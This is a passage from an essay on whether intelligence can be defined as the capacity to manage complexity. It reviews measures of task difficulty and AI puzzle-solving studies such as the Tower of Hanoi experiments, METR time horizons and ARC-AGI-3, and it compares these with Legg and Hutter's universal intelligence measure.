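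*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. The program checked whether a series was arithmetic, geometric, Fibonacci or one of a few other common types, and it looked up missing beginnings and endings of words in a list. For questions it couldn't handle, such as pictures, the researchers gave it the score that random guessing would earn. It averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100, though its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5 and someone had to reformat most of the questions before it could read them. It also did slightly better than people on the C-test, and solved some of the series with high calculated difficulty.

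Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that IQ tests suit people and not machines, rather than that the program was intelligent. They also conclude that the C-test had the same weakness. The reason is that an object's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the computer U. For example, a computer with a single built-in instruction for Fibonacci series can print one with a very short program. According to a standard theorem, switching computers changes the complexity of any object by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This amount hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but the C-test's items have complexities of only 7 to 14 instructions, so the choice of computer can affect the measured complexity more than the choice of item does.

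Sanghi and Dowe had studied IQ tests and stored the usual types of rule in their program, so it needed almost no search to solve an item that would require a long search from someone with no prior knowledge. An item's complexity therefore depends partly on what the solver already knows, even though the calculation of its difficulty ignores the solver. The C-test works for people because most who take it know the order of the alphabet and have practised similar habits of counting and alternating.

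Researchers are still working on tests of this kind. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a "human-agnostic" test for leading AI models that draws on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference.

### How long it takes to find a method

In a letter series, the program that generates the problem is also its solution. Hernández-Orallo later realised that in most tasks the two are different, a distinction that letter series had hidden. A maze may take pages to describe, but if all its walls are joined together, a person can get out by keeping their right hand on the wall. Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence weights each environment by its own complexity, whereas Hernández-Orallo argues that difficulty depends on the complexity of the solution.

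Hernández-Orallo (2018) developed this into a general account in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*. A policy is a program for carrying out a task, and it is acceptable if its average score is at least 1 − ε, where 1 is a perfect score and ε is the tolerance. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable policy, including the steps spent trying and checking other policies. If we ignore the checking steps, this is Levin's measure applied to policies instead of strings. It equals the smallest value of L + log₂ S among acceptable policies, where L is the policy's length and S is the number of steps it runs for.

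The tolerance can make a large difference. Researchers have tested dolphins, sea lions and many other animals by showing them two panels of dots and rewarding them for choosing the panel with fewer (or, in some studies, more). Hernández-Orallo wrote a program that chooses without counting the dots. It throws 100 random points at each panel and picks the one where fewer land on a dot. Although the dots vary in size, it chose correctly 87 per cent of the time. With ten points per panel it was right 75 per cent of the time, and with a single point 57.5 per cent. Many of the animal studies treat 80 per cent as success. By that standard the task is easy and requires no counting, but a perfect score requires a longer or slower program.

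On this account, a single question has no difficulty of its own. If the only question on a test were 6 ÷ 3, the shortest policy would be to answer "2", and the same is true of 1,252 ÷ 626, although it seems harder. The two differ in difficulty only as part of a larger task, such as dividing any two numbers, where memorised answers are no use. Even then, difficulty can depend on the method. Someone who notices that the two numbers in 13,528 ÷ 13,528 are the same can answer at once, but the match doesn't help someone who mechanically follows long division.

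Hernández-Orallo's account also gives a reason why interaction between parts matters so much. Suppose a task has two parts, and the shortest acceptable program for each is 20 bits long. If the solver can tell whether each part is working, it can search for the two programs separately and try at most 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, or about two million. If it can tell only whether the whole thing works, it has to search for both at once among 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. Decomposition, splitting a problem into parts that can be solved nearly independently, makes the search about half a million times shorter in this case. Similarly, a cook can get two sauces right more easily by tasting each one than by tasting them only after they are mixed.

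This arithmetic connects search effort with complexity in the broad sense, because inseparable parts multiply the number of possibilities, while separable parts only add to it. It also shows that separability depends partly on feedback, so someone who finds a way to check each part makes the task less complex for every later solver.

### Packing a knapsack

Calculating search effort exactly is impractical for most tasks, but computer scientists have measures that are easier to compute for some well-studied problems. One such problem is the knapsack problem, in which the solver packs the most value within a weight limit. The rules take a minute to learn and the problem includes every relevant fact, so differences in knowledge matter less than they do in most tests.

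In 2016 Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts gave people knapsack problems that they had graded with a measure called Sahni-k. The measure is based on the greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the item with the most value per kilogram among those that still fit. Sahni-k is the number of items that someone must put in the knapsack first for the greedy algorithm to complete the best selection, so it is 0 if the algorithm succeeds unaided. Suppose the knapsack can hold 10 kilograms, and the items are one that weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £66 and two that weigh 5 kilograms and are worth £50 each. The greedy algorithm takes the heaviest item first, because it is worth £11 per kilogram and the others are worth £10, and then has no room for anything else. If someone first puts in one of the lighter items, the algorithm adds the other and reaches the best total, £100, so Sahni-k is 1.

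People found the best selection less often as Sahni-k rose, and overall only a minority found it. Those who did often found it quickly but seemed not to realise it, and they kept working long after further effort had stopped helping. However, when Murawski and Bossaerts measured performance by the value people had packed, it improved with difficulty. On these problems, people could apparently get close to the best total without finding the best set, much as Hernández-Orallo's program could do well at comparing dots without counting them. Whether people cope with complexity in this experiment therefore depends on whether they are scored on finding the best set or on how close they get to its value.

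Sahni-k has a drawback as a definition of complexity, because it measures how far a particular algorithm falls short. It predicts human success partly because people's attempts resemble the methods programmers devised for computers. A solver who worked entirely differently might find other problems hard.

Juan Pablo Franco, working with Murawski, Bossaerts and others, used a measure less closely tied to one method. Their participants had to decide whether any set of items could reach a target value within the weight limit. The answer is almost always yes when the knapsack holds nearly everything and the target is low, and almost always no when the knapsack is small and the target is high. The probability of a yes drops steeply in a narrow region between these extremes, and computer algorithms typically take longest on problems near this drop. Researchers can tell whether a problem falls in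 this region without solving it, by comparing the limit and the target with the total weight and value of the items.

Franco and colleagues reported in 2021 that people spent more time on problems in the hard region and still got more of them wrong. In 2022 they reported the same pattern in two more tasks. In one, people decided whether a route through a set of points could stay below a given length, and in the other, whether any combination of true and false values satisfied a list of conditions. It is encouraging that one kind of measure predicts both time and accuracy in three tasks that look nothing alike, since a definition of intelligence needs a measure that works for more than one type of puzzle.

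Like Halford's experiment with bar charts, these experiments show how a whole group's accuracy falls, not whether more intelligent people stay accurate for longer. The tasks are also unusually well defined. A patient adjusting insulin has no list of all the relevant weights and values, and a method for finding the hard region of a knapsack problem doesn't help rate the complexity of a dispute over a roof.

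For tasks where some facts are unknown, Perevalov and Grace define complexity as the least information an agent needs to do the task to a given standard. In their example, someone has to divide effort between two activities, and the pay-off from the second is an unknown number between 0 and 1. In one version, the possible combinations lie on a smooth curve, and the best choice shifts slightly whenever the unknown number does, so a perfect decision would take an infinite amount of information. In another, only two combinations can ever be best, so the person only needs to know whether the number is above or below about 0.41, which takes 0.98 bits. The uncertainty is the same in both versions, so the difference in complexity comes from the task. But Perevalov and Grace avoid any dependence on the solver by assuming one that makes the best possible use of everything it learns. Their definition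 therefore measures how much information the solver needs, not how much intelligence it takes to use it.

### Complexity divided by ability

The alternative is to accept that difficulty is relative and explicitly include the solver in the measure. In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) defines the difficulty of a goal as D = C / Q, where C is the goal's intrinsic complexity, the minimum information required to achieve it accurately and completely, and Q is the agent's expected ability at goals of that kind. A goal is difficult when D is above 1 and becomes easier as D falls below 1. A goal with a complexity of 100 has a difficulty of 2 for an agent with an ability of 50 and 0.5 for one with an ability of 200.

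This agrees with everyday experience, since the same recipe can be hard for a beginner and easy for a chef. However, determining C still requires an absolute measure. Q is also a problem, because it is very close to what a measure of intelligence should measure. Hochberg concedes that Q may be impossible to estimate for an individual agent, partly because each attempt makes similar goals less surprising, and he suggests using the average ability of a population instead.

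This affects his index of intelligence relative to difficulty, C × I / Q², where I measures how well the agent actually did. If two agents do equally well on the same goal and one has twice the expected ability of the other, the abler agent gets a quarter of the other's score. That is a reasonable way to measure who exceeded expectations, but it would be an odd way to measure who is more intelligent. If Q were replaced with a population average, the divisor would be the same for everyone, so the ranking on any one goal would depend only on how well each agent did.

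Psychologists who design tests already use relative difficulty, through item response theory. In a common version, the probability that a person of ability θ answers an item correctly is c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). The difficulty b is on the same scale as ability, a is how sharply the item separates abler people from less able ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. On an item with four options, c is 0.25, so a person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5 per cent chance of success. Designers usually estimate b from the answers of people who have already taken the item. These estimates work well for choosing the next question in a test, even though they don't explain why an item is hard.

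Defining difficulty relative to a population of solvers is a problem because the difficulty changes when the population does, even if the task stays the same. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that machines have no normal population, and that a programmer can write a machine that fails the easy items and passes the hard ones. Such a definition also weakens the argument about progress, since anything that defeated present solvers, even a lack of money, would count as complexity.

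### A measure that could carry the definition

Hernández-Orallo's search effort is the best candidate among these measures. It still refers to a solver, but the solver is an imaginary one that blindly tries programs in order of length, not the person or machine taking the test. Using it to define intelligence therefore isn't circular, just as a metre rule is arbitrary but doesn't change with the person being measured. Intelligence would then be the capacity to find acceptable methods that a blind search would take a very long time to find. This definition would be wrong if, for example, people who are intelligent by every other sign did no better than others on problems with longer calculated searches.

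To use the measure, a tester has to specify the task, the tolerance, the number of practice attempts and the instructions that the imaginary solver starts with. The starting instructions are the hardest to settle. Among people with a similar education, a tester can choose basic operations that everyone has, and the results of the C-test suggest that a rough choice may be good enough. No choice is equally neutral for comparing a person with a machine that already contains thousands of ready-made methods, because the tasks that have short solutions will differ between them. Outside small, formal problems such as letter series, nobody can yet calculate the search effort. For the twelve households with the leaking roof, a tester would instead have to judge how many people's decisions depend on one another.

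## Does the definition fit what AI systems can do?

Researchers can give an AI model the same puzzle twenty-five times, then add one piece and start again, and unlike a person, the model will not get tired or remember its earlier attempts. If intelligence is the capacity to manage complexity, more capable models should stay accurate on larger puzzles, and a model that manages a very complex task should rarely fail a much simpler one. The first prediction generally holds, but models also fail tasks that look far simpler than others they pass.

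### Puzzles that grow one piece at a time

The best-known experiment of this kind came from a team at Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, language models that write out long working before they answer. The team wanted to avoid mathematics contests because the questions may have been in a model's training data. For example, people scored higher on one American contest in 2025 than in 2024, but models scored lower, perhaps because they had been trained on the 2024 questions.

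The team used four puzzles instead. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides in a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. Adding disks, checkers, people or blocks makes a puzzle larger without changing its basic rules, and a program can check every move.

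Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, along with OpenAI's o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The reasoning versions often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better, and correct solutions tended to appear late in their reasoning. On the largest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both versions.

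The models' working got longer as the puzzles grew, but it unexpectedly began to shrink when accuracy was close to collapse, even though the models mostly stayed well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on what reasoning models can gain from more computation.

They then put a complete algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. This made almost no difference on either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The result fits poorly with measuring complexity by the effort of finding a method, as Hernández-Orallo does, because these models failed even when given the method. The same short program solves the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks, and each extra disk roughly doubles the running time, which adds only about one unit to his measure, L + log₂ S. Going from five disks to eight therefore adds about three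 units. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, and reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight.

### The replies and the replication

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, arguing that the experiment had measured the wrong thing. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the largest puzzles could not fit within the limit. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, and models got zero for failing to find one. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he admitted to running too few trials.

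Many people shared the comment as a serious refutation, but according to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen said it was a joke filled with errors. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes a post in which Lawsen says he intended "obvious satire" and realised his mistake when a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about as good. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus uses the comment's origin as a joke to dismiss it. The comment should not be trusted on its own authority, but its arithmetic could still be correct, and other people have since checked its main points.

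Lawsen was right about River Crossing. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the general rule that a boat with k seats can take at most 2k − 1 pairs across if k is three or less, and any number of pairs if k is four or more. A boat with three seats can therefore take at most five pairs. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs and those with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that their models had mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

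Length does not explain the collapse. A solution for eight disks has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens. In failed attempts with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and an illegal move is an error rather than a decision to stop early to save space. The randomness with which models normally choose their words does not explain the collapse either. With randomness, the DeepSeek reasoning model still solved about 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles, but it collapsed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues switched the randomness off.

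Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a fixed number of moves per request and started each new request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

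On River Crossing, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well once the researchers removed the impossible puzzles, reliably taking 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat. This is easier than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. Every actor stays with their own agent, and the whole job takes 197 crossings of the same kind. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences work and one wrong crossing can ruin the attempt. Knapsack problems have a similar hard region. The number of people crossing the river is therefore a bad measure of the puzzle's complexity.

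### Small errors over many moves

A solver's accuracy can collapse suddenly as a puzzle gets longer, even if the puzzle has not become too complex for it to understand. If the solver gets each step right with probability p, makes its errors independently and cannot correct them, it completes s steps perfectly with probability pˢ. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, it completes 1,000 steps about 37 per cent of the time, but its probability of completing a million is less than one in 10⁴³⁴. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, it must make no more than about one error in every 1.4 million.

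In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a solver with a constant error rate per move appears to fail suddenly as disks are added. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution for a solver that gets 99.5 per cent of its moves right at every number of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
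| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

This is roughly the pattern that Shojaee and colleagues found, and it involves no limit on how many parts the solver can consider together. But if the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come equally late, on average, however many disks there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12. A constant error rate also does not explain why a solver would write less when the puzzle gets harder. Individual moves apparently became less reliable because of something about the larger puzzles or about the growing record of its own moves that a model has to work from.

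### A million moves without a mistake

When errors accumulate, a system can improve by making fewer of them or by catching them before they spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) shows how much can be done by catching them. The team, mostly from Cognizant AI Lab, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model that does not write out long reasoning.

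Their system makes a separate request for every move, giving the model the rules, a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asking for the next move and the resulting position. The request leaves out all earlier moves, which can number in the hundreds of thousands, so a long history cannot interfere with the model's answer. Herbert Simon's classic account of decomposition would support much the same division of labour.

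The system then collects several answers to each request and counts them as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ). If p is 99.9 per cent, a lead of two votes gives the system about a 35 per cent chance of finishing all million moves correctly, and a lead of three raises this to 99.9 per cent. A billion moves would need a lead of only about four. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra answers per move.

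Voting works only if the errors are largely independent. The system therefore discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. The researchers had noticed that both were signs of unreliable reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Discarding the long and misformatted answers also made two answers to the same request less likely to both be wrong. In the full run, the system settled almost every move within a few votes, though one move took 18 rounds for no apparent reason.

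Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split up the puzzle, but without voting, and failed at eight disks. Dividing the task helps mainly because each part is then small enough to check or repeat with little effort. If each request covered many moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the computation needed for voting would grow exponentially with the number of moves per request.

The result shows that a system can complete an extremely long task without a more intelligent model. But people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as one step, so each request required very little of the model, and the result does not show that the system found a way through a complex problem. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution, not insight, and that the method's usefulness depends on how many important problems can be divided this way. They have begun to let models do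 the dividing, with promising early results on multiplying long numbers.

### When a step cannot stand alone

A few months later, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that isolating every move fails on one puzzle, Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 the strategy and asked for one move at a time, which worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. But o4-mini failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour even with voting, although the solution for 12 has only 168 moves.

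This happened because the errors were unevenly spread. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8 per cent for every move, up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If an answer is right 40 per cent of the time and the wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing correctly to 23 per cent, and a lead of ten reduces it to 2 per cent. Each request starts afresh from the last accepted position, so later steps cannot undo the mistake.

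Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, still has the model predict one move at a time, and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they disagree, it prompts the model to predict the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It discards predictions that contradict moves already made, then chooses the current move by vote. Looking ahead helps because a model that writes out several moves may run into a contradiction and correct the move that caused it. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves.

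Much of the difficulty of the hard moves probably comes from the peculiarities of each model, and no measure calculated from the puzzle alone would predict it. Different models struggled with largely different moves, whereas the same moves should have troubled all of them if the difficulty came from how the checkers interact. The hard moves do seem to be ones that a solver cannot settle without considering several moves together. That would fit the definition, since cutting the task into single moves would have separated parts that interact. But the strategy in the prompt determines every move from the current position, so in principle looking ahead adds nothing.

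### Newer models and harder problems

Puzzles that mostly grow longer only partly test the definition. In *ReEfBench*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) graded logic problems by the number of layers of inference between the premises and the conclusion. For example, it takes one layer to conclude that Rex is a vertebrate from the premises that Rex is a dog and all dogs are vertebrates. Their problems had 3 to 11 layers, included irrelevant premises, and used meaningless words so that general knowledge could not help. They gave 25 models 100 problems at each level and measured how many layers of correct inference each answer contained.

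On the 11-layer problems, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 10.27 layers, while the older and smaller Qwen2.5-32B averaged 2.90. Models that do better on other tests also got further here, as one would expect from the definition. The amount of working a model wrote was a poor guide to how far it got. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 3,500 tokens per problem, while another model needed nearly 17,000 to get only slightly further. A seven-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a larger model's long working wrote about 6,000 tokens and got fewer than five layers deep. The best models came so close to the maximum that these problems can no longer be used to find where they would fail.

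*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine puzzles. These included Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring and the three puzzles from Apple's experiment that involve disks, checkers and boats. The models did well on easy versions, but their accuracy dropped abruptly, often by more than 50 per cent, at a level of difficulty that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and models that did better on one kind of puzzle did not necessarily do better on others.

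Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests that it relies on shallow patterns. But the table of disks and moves shows that accuracy also collapses over a few added disks for a solver that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate. Utsho and colleagues define the point of collapse as the level where accuracy falls fastest, but even a gradual decline has such a level. Their finding that skill does not carry over between the nine puzzles is stronger evidence against the definition, because a single capacity to manage complexity should help with all of them.

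The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The studies show how accuracy changed with complexity in the models they tested, but not where today's models would fail.

### Measuring tasks by length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by task length rather than complexity. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in skilled people's working time, at which its success rate is 50 per cent.

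*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put task-completion time horizons at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR corrected an assumption in its model, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

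The time horizon has clear advantages over complexity as a measure for comparing systems. Anyone can understand an hour of a programmer's work, and the time horizon can be applied to realistic jobs for which nobody can calculate a search effort or count the interacting variables. But the length of a task is a poor guide to its complexity. Addressing 500 envelopes takes a person most of a day and involves one simple step at a time, while a five-minute chess problem may require holding several possible replies in mind. A long task may be hard because its parts interact, because it offers many chances to make a mistake, or because it requires knowledge that most people lack, and the time horizon does not separate these causes.

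The time horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Suppose a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 320 minutes fails at a constant rate per minute of human work. It would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks up to about 103 minutes long, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks shorter than five minutes. Real failure rates are not constant, but the calculation shows why a system may do half a day's work impressively and still be too unreliable for a short job in which mistakes have serious consequences.

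Using human time also makes the measure depend on which people are timed, because their typing speed and years of practice affect the horizon. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do software tasks that take a skilled person an hour half the time, but it nearly always failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which a practised person would solve in about nine minutes at two seconds per move.

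### The model or the software around it

An AI system usually consists of a model and a harness, the software that controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and what it keeps from earlier steps. In the million-move experiment, the harness divided up the task, passed on the position and counted the votes. It is therefore unclear whether the capacity to manage complexity belongs to the model or to the whole system.

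ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments in which the solver gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text available to it at any moment).

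The model was the same in both cases, so the extra 37 percentage points came from the harness or from how well the model and harness worked together. The harness could not have produced this gain alone, since it does not choose the moves. Most of the improvement since March also appeared with the standard harness, and so probably came from better models. Separating these contributions would require testing several models with several harnesses. If the second harness raised every model's score by a similar amount, it would be supplying something that models generally lack. If it helped only the strongest models, its benefit would depend on a model's ability to use it.

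People rely on similar outside help when they draw diagrams of problems too large to hold in their heads. A harness that manages context also handles some of the attention control, keeping what is useful and dropping the rest. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra failed with the standard harness partly because it lost track of information, rather than because it couldn't understand the environments.

Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted in The Decoder, used this kind of reasoning against the Apple experiment. A language model may be unable to list the 32,767 moves for 15 disks without a mistake, but it can write a program that does so immediately, and most chatbots can run such programs. He asked why anyone should judge the model by itself when people use the whole system. Shojaee and colleagues replied that a teacher who asks students to integrate by hand in an exam already knows the answers and wants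 to see what they understand.

Both positions are reasonable, because they suit different questions. Testing the complete system is the right way to find out whether a machine can schedule a hospital's operating theatres. Testing the model with as little help as possible is a better guide to what will happen on a new problem, for which nobody has written a harness or found a way to divide the work. The argument about progress needs both kinds of evidence, because it concerns the total capacity of people and machines but also depends on their handling problems that nobody has yet organised for them.

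### Hard tasks passed and easy tasks failed

The uneven performance of a single model is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the definition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, yet it failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings, and its first mistake could come as early as the fourth. If complexity meant the number of moves, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle should have been the harder of the two.

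Supporters of the definition can reply that River Crossing is the more complex puzzle in the broad sense. In the Tower of Hanoi, a short procedure gives the next move. In River Crossing, moving one person can break the rule on either bank or in the boat, so the solver has to consider all six people together. This is a good reply, and it also explains why 100 pairs were easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro than five. The larger boat let the model treat each pair as a unit and repeat the same crossing.

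But interaction may not be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed. Shojaee and colleagues point out that there are far fewer sequences of 11 crossings to search than sequences of 255 disk moves. They suspect that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. Even with two pairs, its working included a false warning that it had broken a rule. If familiarity explains the difference, the model resembles Sanghi and Dowe's program, which had stored rules for IQ tests, and the model's successes are evidence of its training as much as of its capacity.

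People are uneven too, and even the most intelligent make mistakes, but human abilities tend to come in a predictable order. Someone who can continue the letter series at difficulty 12 can nearly always continue the one at difficulty 9, so a tester can raise the difficulty until a person starts to fail and call that level their capacity. For language models, the order depends on the model, the wording and the harness. Someone who saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make a hundred correct disk moves in a row would have had little reason to expect it to fail after a few crossings with six people and a boat.

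## Do other definitions of intelligence do better?

Defining intelligence as the capacity to manage complexity fits human test results fairly well, but it doesn't easily explain why an AI model can solve a long puzzle and fail a short one. Every definition of intelligence explains some cases poorly, so this is a reason to abandon the complexity definition only if another definition explains such cases better.

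### Four hard cases

Hardly anyone would call a pocket calculator intelligent, though it can multiply two five-digit numbers instantly. The digits interact, because each one in the middle of the answer depends on several digits of both numbers and on carries from the columns to its right. Legg and Hutter remark in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) that numerical computation once seemed a hallmark of human intelligence and is now trivial for a machine.

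A slime mould, a brainless organism that creeps towards food, can find the shortest path through a maze. In a 2011 experiment that Chen cites, a gradient of chemical attractants helped guide it. Chen argues that nobody would consider a slime mould more intelligent than a person, even if it solved the maze faster.

The next case is a puzzle about a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover it exactly? Someone who tries one arrangement after another can go on for hours. But every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, so no arrangement works. The solution takes one insight and a comparison of two numbers.

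Finally, imagine a planning office that applies thousands of interacting rules to hundreds of applications at once. No one person could follow it all, but the office loses files and issues contradictory decisions, and it wrote many of the rules itself.

If managing complexity just means handling many interacting parts, the calculator and the office look intelligent, and the person who solves the chessboard puzzle gets little credit. The definition does better with Hernández-Orallo's measure, which is the effort needed to find a method by blind search. The calculator then gets no credit, because engineers found its method, and the slime mould gets very little, because evolution found most of its method. The person who thinks of counting colours gets a lot of credit, while the office gets little because it seldom finds a method that works.

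### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight in the sum. The sum, Υ(π), is the agent's intelligence.

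Suppose one environment has a complexity of 10 bits and another has a complexity of 20. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that collects no reward in the simple environment would have to collect all the reward in 1,024 environments of the complex kind to make up for it. The measure gives complex environments less weight, which is the opposite of what someone might expect from the complexity definition.

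Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that use the razor correctly to score higher on average.

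The measure can still include complex tasks, because an environment can have low Kolmogorov complexity and be complex in the broad sense. For example, a few short rules about how cells on a grid change can produce patterns with a huge number of interacting parts. But the preference for short programs is hard to justify. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor helps an agent choose between explanations of the same evidence, but it doesn't imply that an agent that succeeds in simple worlds is more intelligent than one that succeeds in complicated ones.

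The effect is also too large. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, since only finitely many programs are that short. Yet *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the weights replace an actual measure of difficulty.

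The score also depends on the choice of computer, as Kolmogorov complexity does. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for any single environment, some choice of computer makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on how it performs there. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the computer can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the computer is simple. Even with a fixed computer, nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that it is computable only in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

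### Learning from little experience

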